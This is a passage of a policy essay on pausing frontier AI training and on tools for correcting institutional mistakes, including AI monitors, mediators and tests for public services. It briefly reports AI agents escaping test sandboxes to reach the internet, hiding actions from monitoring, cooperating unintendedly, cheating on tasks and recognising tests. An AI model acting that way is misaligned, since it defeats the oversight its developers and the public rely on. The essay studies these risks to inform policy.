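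A company could avoid such a rule by making many small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait. Older models could also keep working on the next one during the wait.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes repairs that include moving training and testing into an offline environment.

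The pause worked fairly well as a correction because staff had a specific fault to look for and could test whether they had fixed it. It also helped outsiders, since one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. But OpenAI alone decided when to resume. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed its systems earlier in the year, reported on 22 October that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

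On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continued, and that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

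It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The figure does not show how many of the issues were serious, and securing computers does not make a model's behaviour any safer.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exemption for safety research. In the example above, where a model takes ten days to build, this would still allow about 15 models a year. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. They are also much smaller than the delay he called for in September, since six weeks is about a tenth of "an extra year".

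The delay did not stop new products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, before it paused the general release of new frontier models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan.

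### Why companies and countries do not slow down alone

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in *Part 2* because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in that time, and its customers might move to a less careful competitor. The company could agree with its competitors to slow down together, but such agreements can break competition law, so the companies would need the government's help.

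The leaders of the United States and China have both reacted badly to the idea of a slowdown. President Donald Trump rejected it soon after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the technology writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and China's Global Times newspaper described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. They have some reason to think so, because Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips and says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

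But the US government has slowed particular models. Besides the order against Fable 5, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). The government has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It seems to believe that it may stop a dangerous product but should not limit the pace of the whole industry. This policy can deal with dangers that officials recognise in a finished model, but it does little about accidents during training or about courts and parliaments that cannot keep up.

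Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might develop powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this is an objection only to a unilateral pause, not to one that China also observed. Amodei does not say whether he would want a joint pause. Much of the disagreement over a pause would become clearer if people treated whether they would want a joint pause and whether China would agree to it as separate questions.

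### Whether people would use the time

Barak finds the need for safety research the most convincing reason to slow down. Safety researchers already exist and have models to study, and AI agents now help them work faster. But they may not know when they have finished. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

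Barak is more doubtful about giving society time to adapt. He thinks governments might not use a pause well, especially if they respond to AI as slowly as they have to climate change rather than as quickly as they did to COVID-19. The European Union has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI, but extra time does not by itself produce inspectors who can enforce them. A pause could even make reform less likely if it reassured voters that someone had dealt with the problem.

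The earlier formula for how far institutions fall behind implies that a pause would help them catch up, but that the gain would fade once growth resumed. When AI agents' work doubled every four months, institutions that needed a year to close half the gap kept up with 25% of the work. If the work stopped growing for six weeks while institutions kept adapting, that share would rise to about 31%, but half of the gain would be gone three months after growth resumed. A full year's pause would raise the share to 62.5%, but a year after growth resumed it would be back to about 27%.

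The gain lasts only if development stays slower or institutions permanently adapt faster. Institutions would permanently keep up with 40% of the work if it doubled every eight months instead of every four, or if they learned to adapt twice as fast. A short pause is therefore worth much more if a government uses it to build a faster regulator than if it only clears a backlog.

These figures also hold only if the amount of AI work stops growing. A pause in training would not stop that growth, because businesses could spend years finding new uses for existing models.

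The remaining reason to slow down is that companies in a race may neglect safety. A pause that covered all of them would remove some of the pressure, but Barak points out that it could move the race elsewhere. If companies could not train better models, they might compete harder for customers before the pause ended. For example, they could offer hospitals long contracts at low prices, and the hospitals might let their old systems lapse sooner. Countries could do as much research as possible just below the agreed limit and stockpile chips and ideas, so that progress jumped when the pause ended.

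### How slowing could make mistakes harder to correct

Barak fears that a pause could entrench today's leading AI companies, much as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the existing nuclear powers. The treaty limits nuclear-power status to countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and the same five countries have held it ever since. He thinks this restriction was worth it for nuclear weapons, but that AI has far more peaceful uses, so more people would lose by being shut out.

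The risks of slowing AI development depend on how governments limit it. If they barred every company from improving on its own best model, the leading companies would stay ahead. If they set the same capability limit for all of them, other companies could catch up. Customers would then have more suppliers to choose from, but more companies would have models close to the dangerous level.

Strict safety rules can also favour large companies, which can afford more lawyers. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, who says Amodei's law would let the leading companies write the rules and shut others out. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so it would not burden most small ones. But a newcomer would have to meet all the requirements as soon as it became a serious competitor.

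Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to restrain the officials who could shut AI systems down. The concern is fair because a regulator that can block any model could use that power against companies that annoy the government. Courts, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but they would also slow the regulator.

A slowdown would also be hard to verify. When Anthropic proposed a verifiable pause in June, companies had no way to confirm that their rivals had stopped, no agreed limit on the pace of progress, and no organisation with the standing to call a pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It is much harder for inspectors to tell what a data centre is doing than it was to count intermediate-range missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. Barak notes that a company might disguise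 training as inference (running a finished model), and that inspectors may struggle to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable.

To catch every disguised AI project, inspectors would have to monitor computing around the world very closely. A government with that access could use it for much more than enforcing a pause. But weak inspections would favour whoever was most willing to cheat, and a secret project would have fewer outsiders to notice its mistakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says Anthropic's June warning understated how hard it will be to control this kind of AI.

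Slowing development would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, many people would die because of a long delay. A short delay might cause far fewer deaths, because a new drug needs years of trials however quickly a model helps to design it, and researchers could keep using existing models.

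### Learning from gradual release

AI companies have usually released each new model to the public fairly soon after training it, then used what they learned to make the next one safer. Barak calls this iterative deployment and worries that fear of AI will end it. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, and he thinks this has spread the benefits of AI and taught people about its risks.

He also argues that monitoring can make public release safer than it looks. An intelligence officer in North Korea might try an American model if he risked only a refusal, but he would be more cautious if the company might discover his plan. Monitoring would deter spies and criminals who expect to be caught, but not someone who can run an open model on his own computer.

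A pause in training would not end this kind of learning, because people would keep using existing models, but a pause in releases might. If companies kept training for a year but released nothing, the public would get a year's progress all at once. Schools and hospitals would have had no chance to find smaller problems along the way, and the harms that Gans thinks people can discover only through use would appear later and possibly on a larger scale.

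Learning by use is still too risky for abilities such as designing biological weapons. Companies could withhold those abilities and release the rest of the model if the safeguards that separate the two are strong enough.

### Slowing down in the open

Some supporters of a pause also want to avoid concentrating AI in a few hands. Barak was pleasantly surprised by *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that combines a slower pace with complete transparency about research and wide access to AI. Companies that had to publish their research would find it harder to keep a secret lead. Outside scientists could spot mistakes, and other companies could catch up while the leaders waited.

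Publishing research openly also has drawbacks. It could help criminals as well as scientists, and companies would have less reason to fund discoveries that competitors could copy. Governments might therefore have to keep some findings secret, such as how to bypass a model's safeguards, and someone would have to decide which findings to withhold.

Companies have already started to use embedded evaluators, a more modest kind of openness. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement made in October, and reported in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A regulator would need this sort of information to limit the speed of AI development. But thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect valuable research. He also doubts that audits will change much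 unless someone can act on the findings.

### When a slower pace would help

Slowing AI is most likely to help when it slows the activity that causes the harm. A government worried that hospital staff will lose skills by relying on AI should limit how hospitals use it instead of delaying the next model. But if the concern is that AI systems will improve themselves faster than anyone can study them, the government has good reason to slow the development of those systems directly.

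A slowdown would help only if somebody had the staff, money and authority to use the extra time. Six more months would help water companies, for example, only if they ordered new equipment in that time. Governments could publish what they intend to do during a slowdown, such as passing a reporting law or setting up an inspection team, so that voters could see whether they had done it.

A slowdown should cover the rivals that could otherwise take the lead, and outsiders should be able to check that they comply. A company acting alone can still usefully pause for a few weeks to fix a specific fault, as OpenAI did. But a year's delay by one company would mostly change who builds the next model, unless others followed.

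During a pause, people outside the leading companies, including courts, journalists and independent researchers, should keep access to existing AI so that they can go on learning from it. The rules should also let new companies catch up. Otherwise, the public could have fewer alternatives to the leading companies when the pause ends, even with more laws in place.

People need a way to end a slowdown that turns out to be a mistake. If it had only an end date, companies could resume before anyone had solved the problem. A slowdown that lasted until scientists proved AI was safe might never end, because nobody knows what that proof would look like. Governments could instead set a slowdown to expire after a year unless the legislature votes publicly to renew it. Legislators would base that vote on evidence from evaluators who do not work for the companies or for the officials enforcing the slowdown.

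## How AI could help a society correct itself, and how to test whether it can

Evaluators who advise a legislature on whether to extend a slowdown may have more records than any team of people could read. AI can help them, as it helped the investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face. It could also help people agree on a response, monitor the officials responsible and carry out repairs. Researchers have tested some of these uses but have rarely checked whether anything changed afterwards.

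### Finding more errors than anyone can fix

Suppose a national benefits agency decides a million cases a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Its reviewers have time to re-examine 3,000 cases. If they choose at random, they will find about 30 of the 10,000 mistakes. Suppose instead that an AI system reads every file first and flags 90% of the wrong decisions, along with 2% of the right ones. It will flag 28,800 cases, of which 9,000 were decided wrongly. Reviewers who examine 3,000 of the flagged cases will find about 940 mistakes, roughly thirty times as many as before.

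Most mistakes would still stand, because the reviewers would need almost ten years to check one year's flags. An AI system that flagged 99% of the wrong decisions would hardly help, since the reviewers would find 1,000 mistakes instead of 940. If the agency doubled the number of reviewers, they would find nearly 1,900. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would help about as much as doubling the reviewers.

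The agency gains most if the AI also shows that many mistakes have one cause. If a badly written rule causes 4,000 mistakes a year, an official with the authority to change the rule could prevent them all with one decision. If nobody has that authority, the agency has only a longer list of known mistakes, which doesn't help the people who were wrongly refused if it stays secret. If outsiders can see the list, journalists and courts could use it to press for a change.

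People also have to believe a correction before they act on it. In a 2024 experiment, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT, which correctly identified 90% of the false ones. On average, the verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, and people lost confidence in true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly marked as false. Fact-checks written by humans did help. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. The way an AI presents a correction may matter too, since conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

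Forecasts can help people notice a mistake by giving them something to compare with the result. If a ministry predicts that 2% of applicants will appeal under a new rule and 6% do, it has a reason to review the rule. Danny Halawi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a forecasting system built on language models had an average error score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on prediction websites. (Lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25.) Models have improved a great deal since then. Even a system slightly less accurate than a crowd could be useful, because it could forecast the results of thousands of small decisions that no crowd would bother with.

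The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models can now tell a test from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. An auditor who checks a benefits system only with obvious test cases might miss faults for the same reason, so it is safer to check some real decisions as well.

### Helping people agree

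When somebody points out a possible mistake, people may disagree about whether it is one and what to do about it. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published results from an AI mediator they had built for such disagreements, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly the members would endorse each draft. The members then criticise the best statement, and the system revises it to take account of their objections.

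The experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a fairly modest lead. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the researchers thought the system's main promise was that it could make deliberation quick, fair and possible on a large scale.

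Groups were also less divided after using the system. At first its statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism they gave the minority more weight than its numbers warranted. This could help a group correct a mistake, because the person who noticed it may well be in the minority.

A group can like a statement and move closer together while agreeing on something false, so agreement doesn't show that the group has corrected a mistake. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not argue that deliberation should aim at consensus. Researchers could test the system more directly by giving one member of each group evidence that overturns the obvious answer, then checking whether the final statement includes that evidence.

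For some decisions, a clear account of a disagreement would be more useful than a compromise. Pol.is asks people to vote on each other's statements and groups those who vote alike, so everyone can see where the groups differ. A council could use it to learn, for example, that nearly all the people who want to keep its AI system have never had an application refused.

AI mediators may also put off some of the people whose views matter most. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study, in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would help to run, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If a city used an AI mediator to run a discussion of complaints about its AI system, the sceptics might stay away and the remaining participants might reach an easy but misleading consensus.

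Others don't take part because they have no time. AI can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would let many more people take part, but a representative with outdated information could keep arguing for a view its user had given up. The user would also miss arguments that might have changed her mind.

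### Monitoring officials

A parliament or a court can order a change only if it knows what officials are doing. In an essay on Windows on Theory, Barak argues that AI knows little beyond its task and follows rules predictably, which makes it a poor judge of when to disobey but could make it an excellent monitor. Governments hesitate to show secret files to human inspectors because the inspectors will remember what they read. They could let an AI monitor read far more and then erase its memory. Officials also could not hide wrongdoing from the monitor by flooding it with documents.

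Barak wants oversight bodies, journalists and citizens to have strong models too. A reporter could use one to compare ten years of government contracts with the register of company directors, and a small parliamentary committee could check a ministry's claims without waiting for the ministry to explain its data. He complains that many people in government, universities and the media barely understand what AI can already do, so some would need training as well as access.

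An AI monitor is only as independent as whoever decides which violations it reports and who receives the reports. If the ministry under inspection decides both, it can leave its own abuses off the list of reportable violations, and erasing the monitor's memory would then destroy its evidence of them. The legislature could write the list instead, while a court kept a sealed record of what the monitor had read and reported. This would weaken the secrecy that made the monitor acceptable to the ministry, but without some lasting record nobody could investigate the monitor itself.

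The same technology can be used to watch the public. Barak suggests that AI monitors could check people's conversations with powerful models for signs that someone is building a weapon. The monitors would have clear limits on what they could report, strict rules would control how long companies kept the data, and no human could access it. This is better than letting officials read the conversations. But the monitors would become a powerful tool of repression if a government could quietly add "criticism of the president" to the list of things to report.

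Barak's case for using AI to monitor other AI depends on what he calls "bounded misalignment". His impression is that today's models may misunderstand an instruction or cheat to complete a task, but do not secretly pursue goals unrelated to it. If he is right, a monitor will not conspire with the model it watches, and an AI company can use one or more monitors as capable as that model. He accepts that stronger models might scheme. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents cooperated in ways their developer did not intend, but this does not show that a monitor with different instructions would have joined in.

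Even monitors that never conspire can miss the same violations, because AI models often make the same mistakes. Bernardi and colleagues describe how this weakness could grow as people come to rely on AI auditors to review AI-produced work and records that they cannot check unaided. People may then be unable to tell whether the auditors are any good. To keep that ability, inspectors could occasionally plant violations and see whether the monitor reports them.

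### Carrying out repairs

AI may already be most useful for repairs where people can quickly check the result. In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. Software is a favourable case because a computer can test whether a repair stops the attack and whether the program still works.

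Many organisations also fail to apply fixes that already exist. Barak notes that hospitals and city halls often cannot afford full-time security staff, and suggests that AI agents could install updates and watch their networks day and night. The benefits agency could use AI to find everyone affected by a faulty rule and calculate what it owed them. It should test the calculation on a few hundred cases first, because a mistake could lead it to pay 4,000 people the wrong amount in an afternoon.

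### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

People rarely have to rely on a single correction. Bernardi and colleagues trace how a new AI ability comes to do damage. A company develops the ability, it becomes available, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. The first two stages concern the technology itself. Society can adapt at the last three by

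- avoiding the harmful use,
- defending against the initial harm when the use happens anyway, or
- remedying the wider effects.

The city benefits office from earlier is a small instance of one of their examples, the gradual loss of control to AI systems that make important decisions. The office receives 40,000 applications a year, and its system wrongly refuses 200 people with a particular disability. To avoid the harm, the council could let the system approve applications but require a person to decide every refusal. To defend against it, an independent team could check proposed refusals before the office sent them out, and the council could protect staff who report problems. To remedy it, the office could make emergency payments during appeals, repay people who win, and tell other councils that use the same system.

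These measures reduce harm more together than alone. If human decisions prevented half of the 200 wrongful refusals, the check caught 60% of the rest, and the remedies made up for three quarters of the remaining loss, the total harm would equal that of ten wrongful refusals with no remedy. That is a 95% reduction, while no single measure achieves more than 75%. The reduction would be smaller if the caseworkers, the independent team and the appeals staff all relied on the same AI model.

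Bernardi and colleagues recommend that institutions repeat three steps: assess the risks, compare possible responses and choose among them, then carry out the choice and measure whether it worked. The benefits office could begin by comparing refusal rates for different groups, then compare the cost of human decisions with that of an independent check. A year later, it should find out how many wrongful refusals remain. The office could easily skip this last step once the council has announced a reform and the newspapers have lost interest.

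The framework is useful for thinking of possible measures, but it is not evidence that they work. Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claims about the merits of their examples. They also point out that societies can be slow to act even when the danger and the remedy are well known, as with smoking.

Governments have to decide how much to spend on such measures before they have good evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that global frameworks for managing AI risks are immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

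*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adds that the report considers societal resilience important to investigate further, and that policymakers are still deciding how to fund and evaluate it. It also relays the report's explanation that organisations invest too little in resilience because the benefits are spread across society, so whoever pays for it receives only a small part of them. For instance, a hospital that publishes a full account of an AI failure is embarrassed by it, while other hospitals benefit from the lesson.

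### What existing indicators measure

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) try to measure how well prepared a whole country is, using three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers the conditions that expose a society to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what it can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term preparations, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

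They tried the framework on Australia, using public data about cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. They found several weaknesses, including in stockpiles for health emergencies and security practices across government. But they did not give the country a score, and they could not say whether it was prepared enough. Nobody has defined adequate preparation, and much of their data consisted of international rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. Some of the data was also out of date.

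Preparedness rankings can be badly misleading. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues found useful for biological risks, ranked the United States first in the world and the United Kingdom second. Both then recorded more COVID-19 deaths per person than many lower-ranked countries. Differences in population age and in how countries counted deaths explain part of this, but having laboratories and plans clearly did not guarantee that governments would use them well.

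The Medicare breach revealed another kind of weakness that national indicators would probably miss. Australia could have had plenty of security specialists and still left OpenAI's warning unread in an inbox. Anyone could have found the delay beforehand by sending a test email.

Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to measure how companies that deploy AI agents affect society's resilience. They chose 16 indicators and looked for evidence of each in 21 public Microsoft documents. Coverage was strongest where resilience also helped sell products, such as defensive security tools and ways to verify an agent's identity. Coverage was weaker on firm limits set in advance, duties to shut systems down, compensation for people harmed, and public reporting of incidents.

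The search also showed that little can be learned from counting mentions. Excerpts about risk thresholds and repairing errors were among the most common, yet the documents contained few firm commitments on either. The study could not show what Microsoft does in private, and Simons and colleagues have not yet tested whether other researchers would classify the excerpts the same way. They also don't know whether companies that score well have fewer or less serious incidents, and they propose using incident databases to find out.

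Tran found that national statistics mostly measure resources. In the International Monetary Fund's 2023 index of preparedness to adopt AI, for example, the United States scored 0.77, France 0.70 and China 0.64. The higher score does not mean that the United States is better at correcting mistakes. A count of researchers does not show whether a ministry keeps its experts when a contract ends, and good internet connections do not show whether one agency learns from another's failure. In his sources for the three countries, Tran found few comparable records that traced a complaint to a completed change, and no comparable evidence that public services could afford to leave their suppliers. He treats this as missing evidence, not as proof that the countries cannot do these things.

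He recommends that researchers follow particular decisions over time and establish when a problem first became visible, whether someone with authority learned of it, how that person responded, and whether a workable alternative still existed. They should include cases where officials reviewed a system and kept it, since an institution can consider a complaint properly and reasonably reject it.

### Testing one public service

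A public service can collect this kind of evidence before a real failure happens. The benefits office could run three tests each year, with an outside auditor choosing the cases and dates. The limits below are illustrative, and the council should set its own before the tests begin.

| Test | What the office does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to change | Handles 20 complaints about wrongful refusals that the auditor has planted, mixed with 20 unfounded ones | A valid complaint never reaches anyone who can act, or a correction takes more than 30 days |
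| Change of supplier | Moves a copy of its records to another system and runs 1,000 past cases through it | The move takes longer than the supplier's notice period, or the new system repeats the old one's serious mistakes |
| A day without the system | Decides the day's urgent cases by hand, with no advance warning to staff | An urgent case misses its deadline, or staff make more mistakes than an agreed limit |

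The time limit for resolving complaints should depend on how long people can bear the harm. If most applicants run out of money after 30 days, a correction on day 60 is a failure even if it is quicker than last year's. The auditor should also record when each complaint moves from one step to the next. If staff confirm a mistake in three days and then wait 40 for a manager's approval, the office needs to let someone closer to the work approve corrections, and a better AI system for finding errors would make little difference. The test includes unfounded complaints, which staff should reject with good reasons, because otherwise an office could pass by granting every complaint.

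The office might correct all 20 refusals without being able to fix their cause. For at least one planted fault, the auditor should therefore time how long the office takes to change the rule or the software, working in a test copy so that real applicants are not affected. Even if the office handles all 20 valid complaints properly, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The auditor would need 59 complaints without a failure to bring that figure below 5%.

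The supplier test should include many more disabled applicants than an ordinary sample would, because they are the people the old system wrongly refused. Repeating the test each year would show whether the office was becoming more dependent. If the move took four weeks one year and ten the next, the council should worry even if its contract guaranteed twelve weeks' notice.

Passing the day without the system would show only that the office could survive a short failure. The office receives about 160 applications each working day. Suppose 16 are urgent, and the eight remaining caseworkers can each decide five by hand. They could easily handle the urgent cases, and the office would pass. But 120 applications would be left over, and after a month without the system there would be about 2,500. To give up the system for good, the office would need 32 caseworkers, 24 more than it has. Knowing the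 shortfall would let the council compare the cost of hiring and training them with the harm from keeping a faulty system. To protect applicants, the office should check the day's decisions against the system's afterwards and have a person review any that differ.

The same measures can show whether AI helps with correction. A government could choose 20 of its 40 benefits offices at random and give them an AI system that sorts complaints and looks for patterns in them. After a year, it would compare how many wrongful refusals each group had reversed within 30 days. If the offices with AI had flagged five times as many errors but reversed no more refusals, the system would have failed to improve correction, however accurate it was. If they had reversed more but did worse on the day staff worked without the system, the government would have to decide whether faster corrections now were worth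 the loss of skills that staff might need later.
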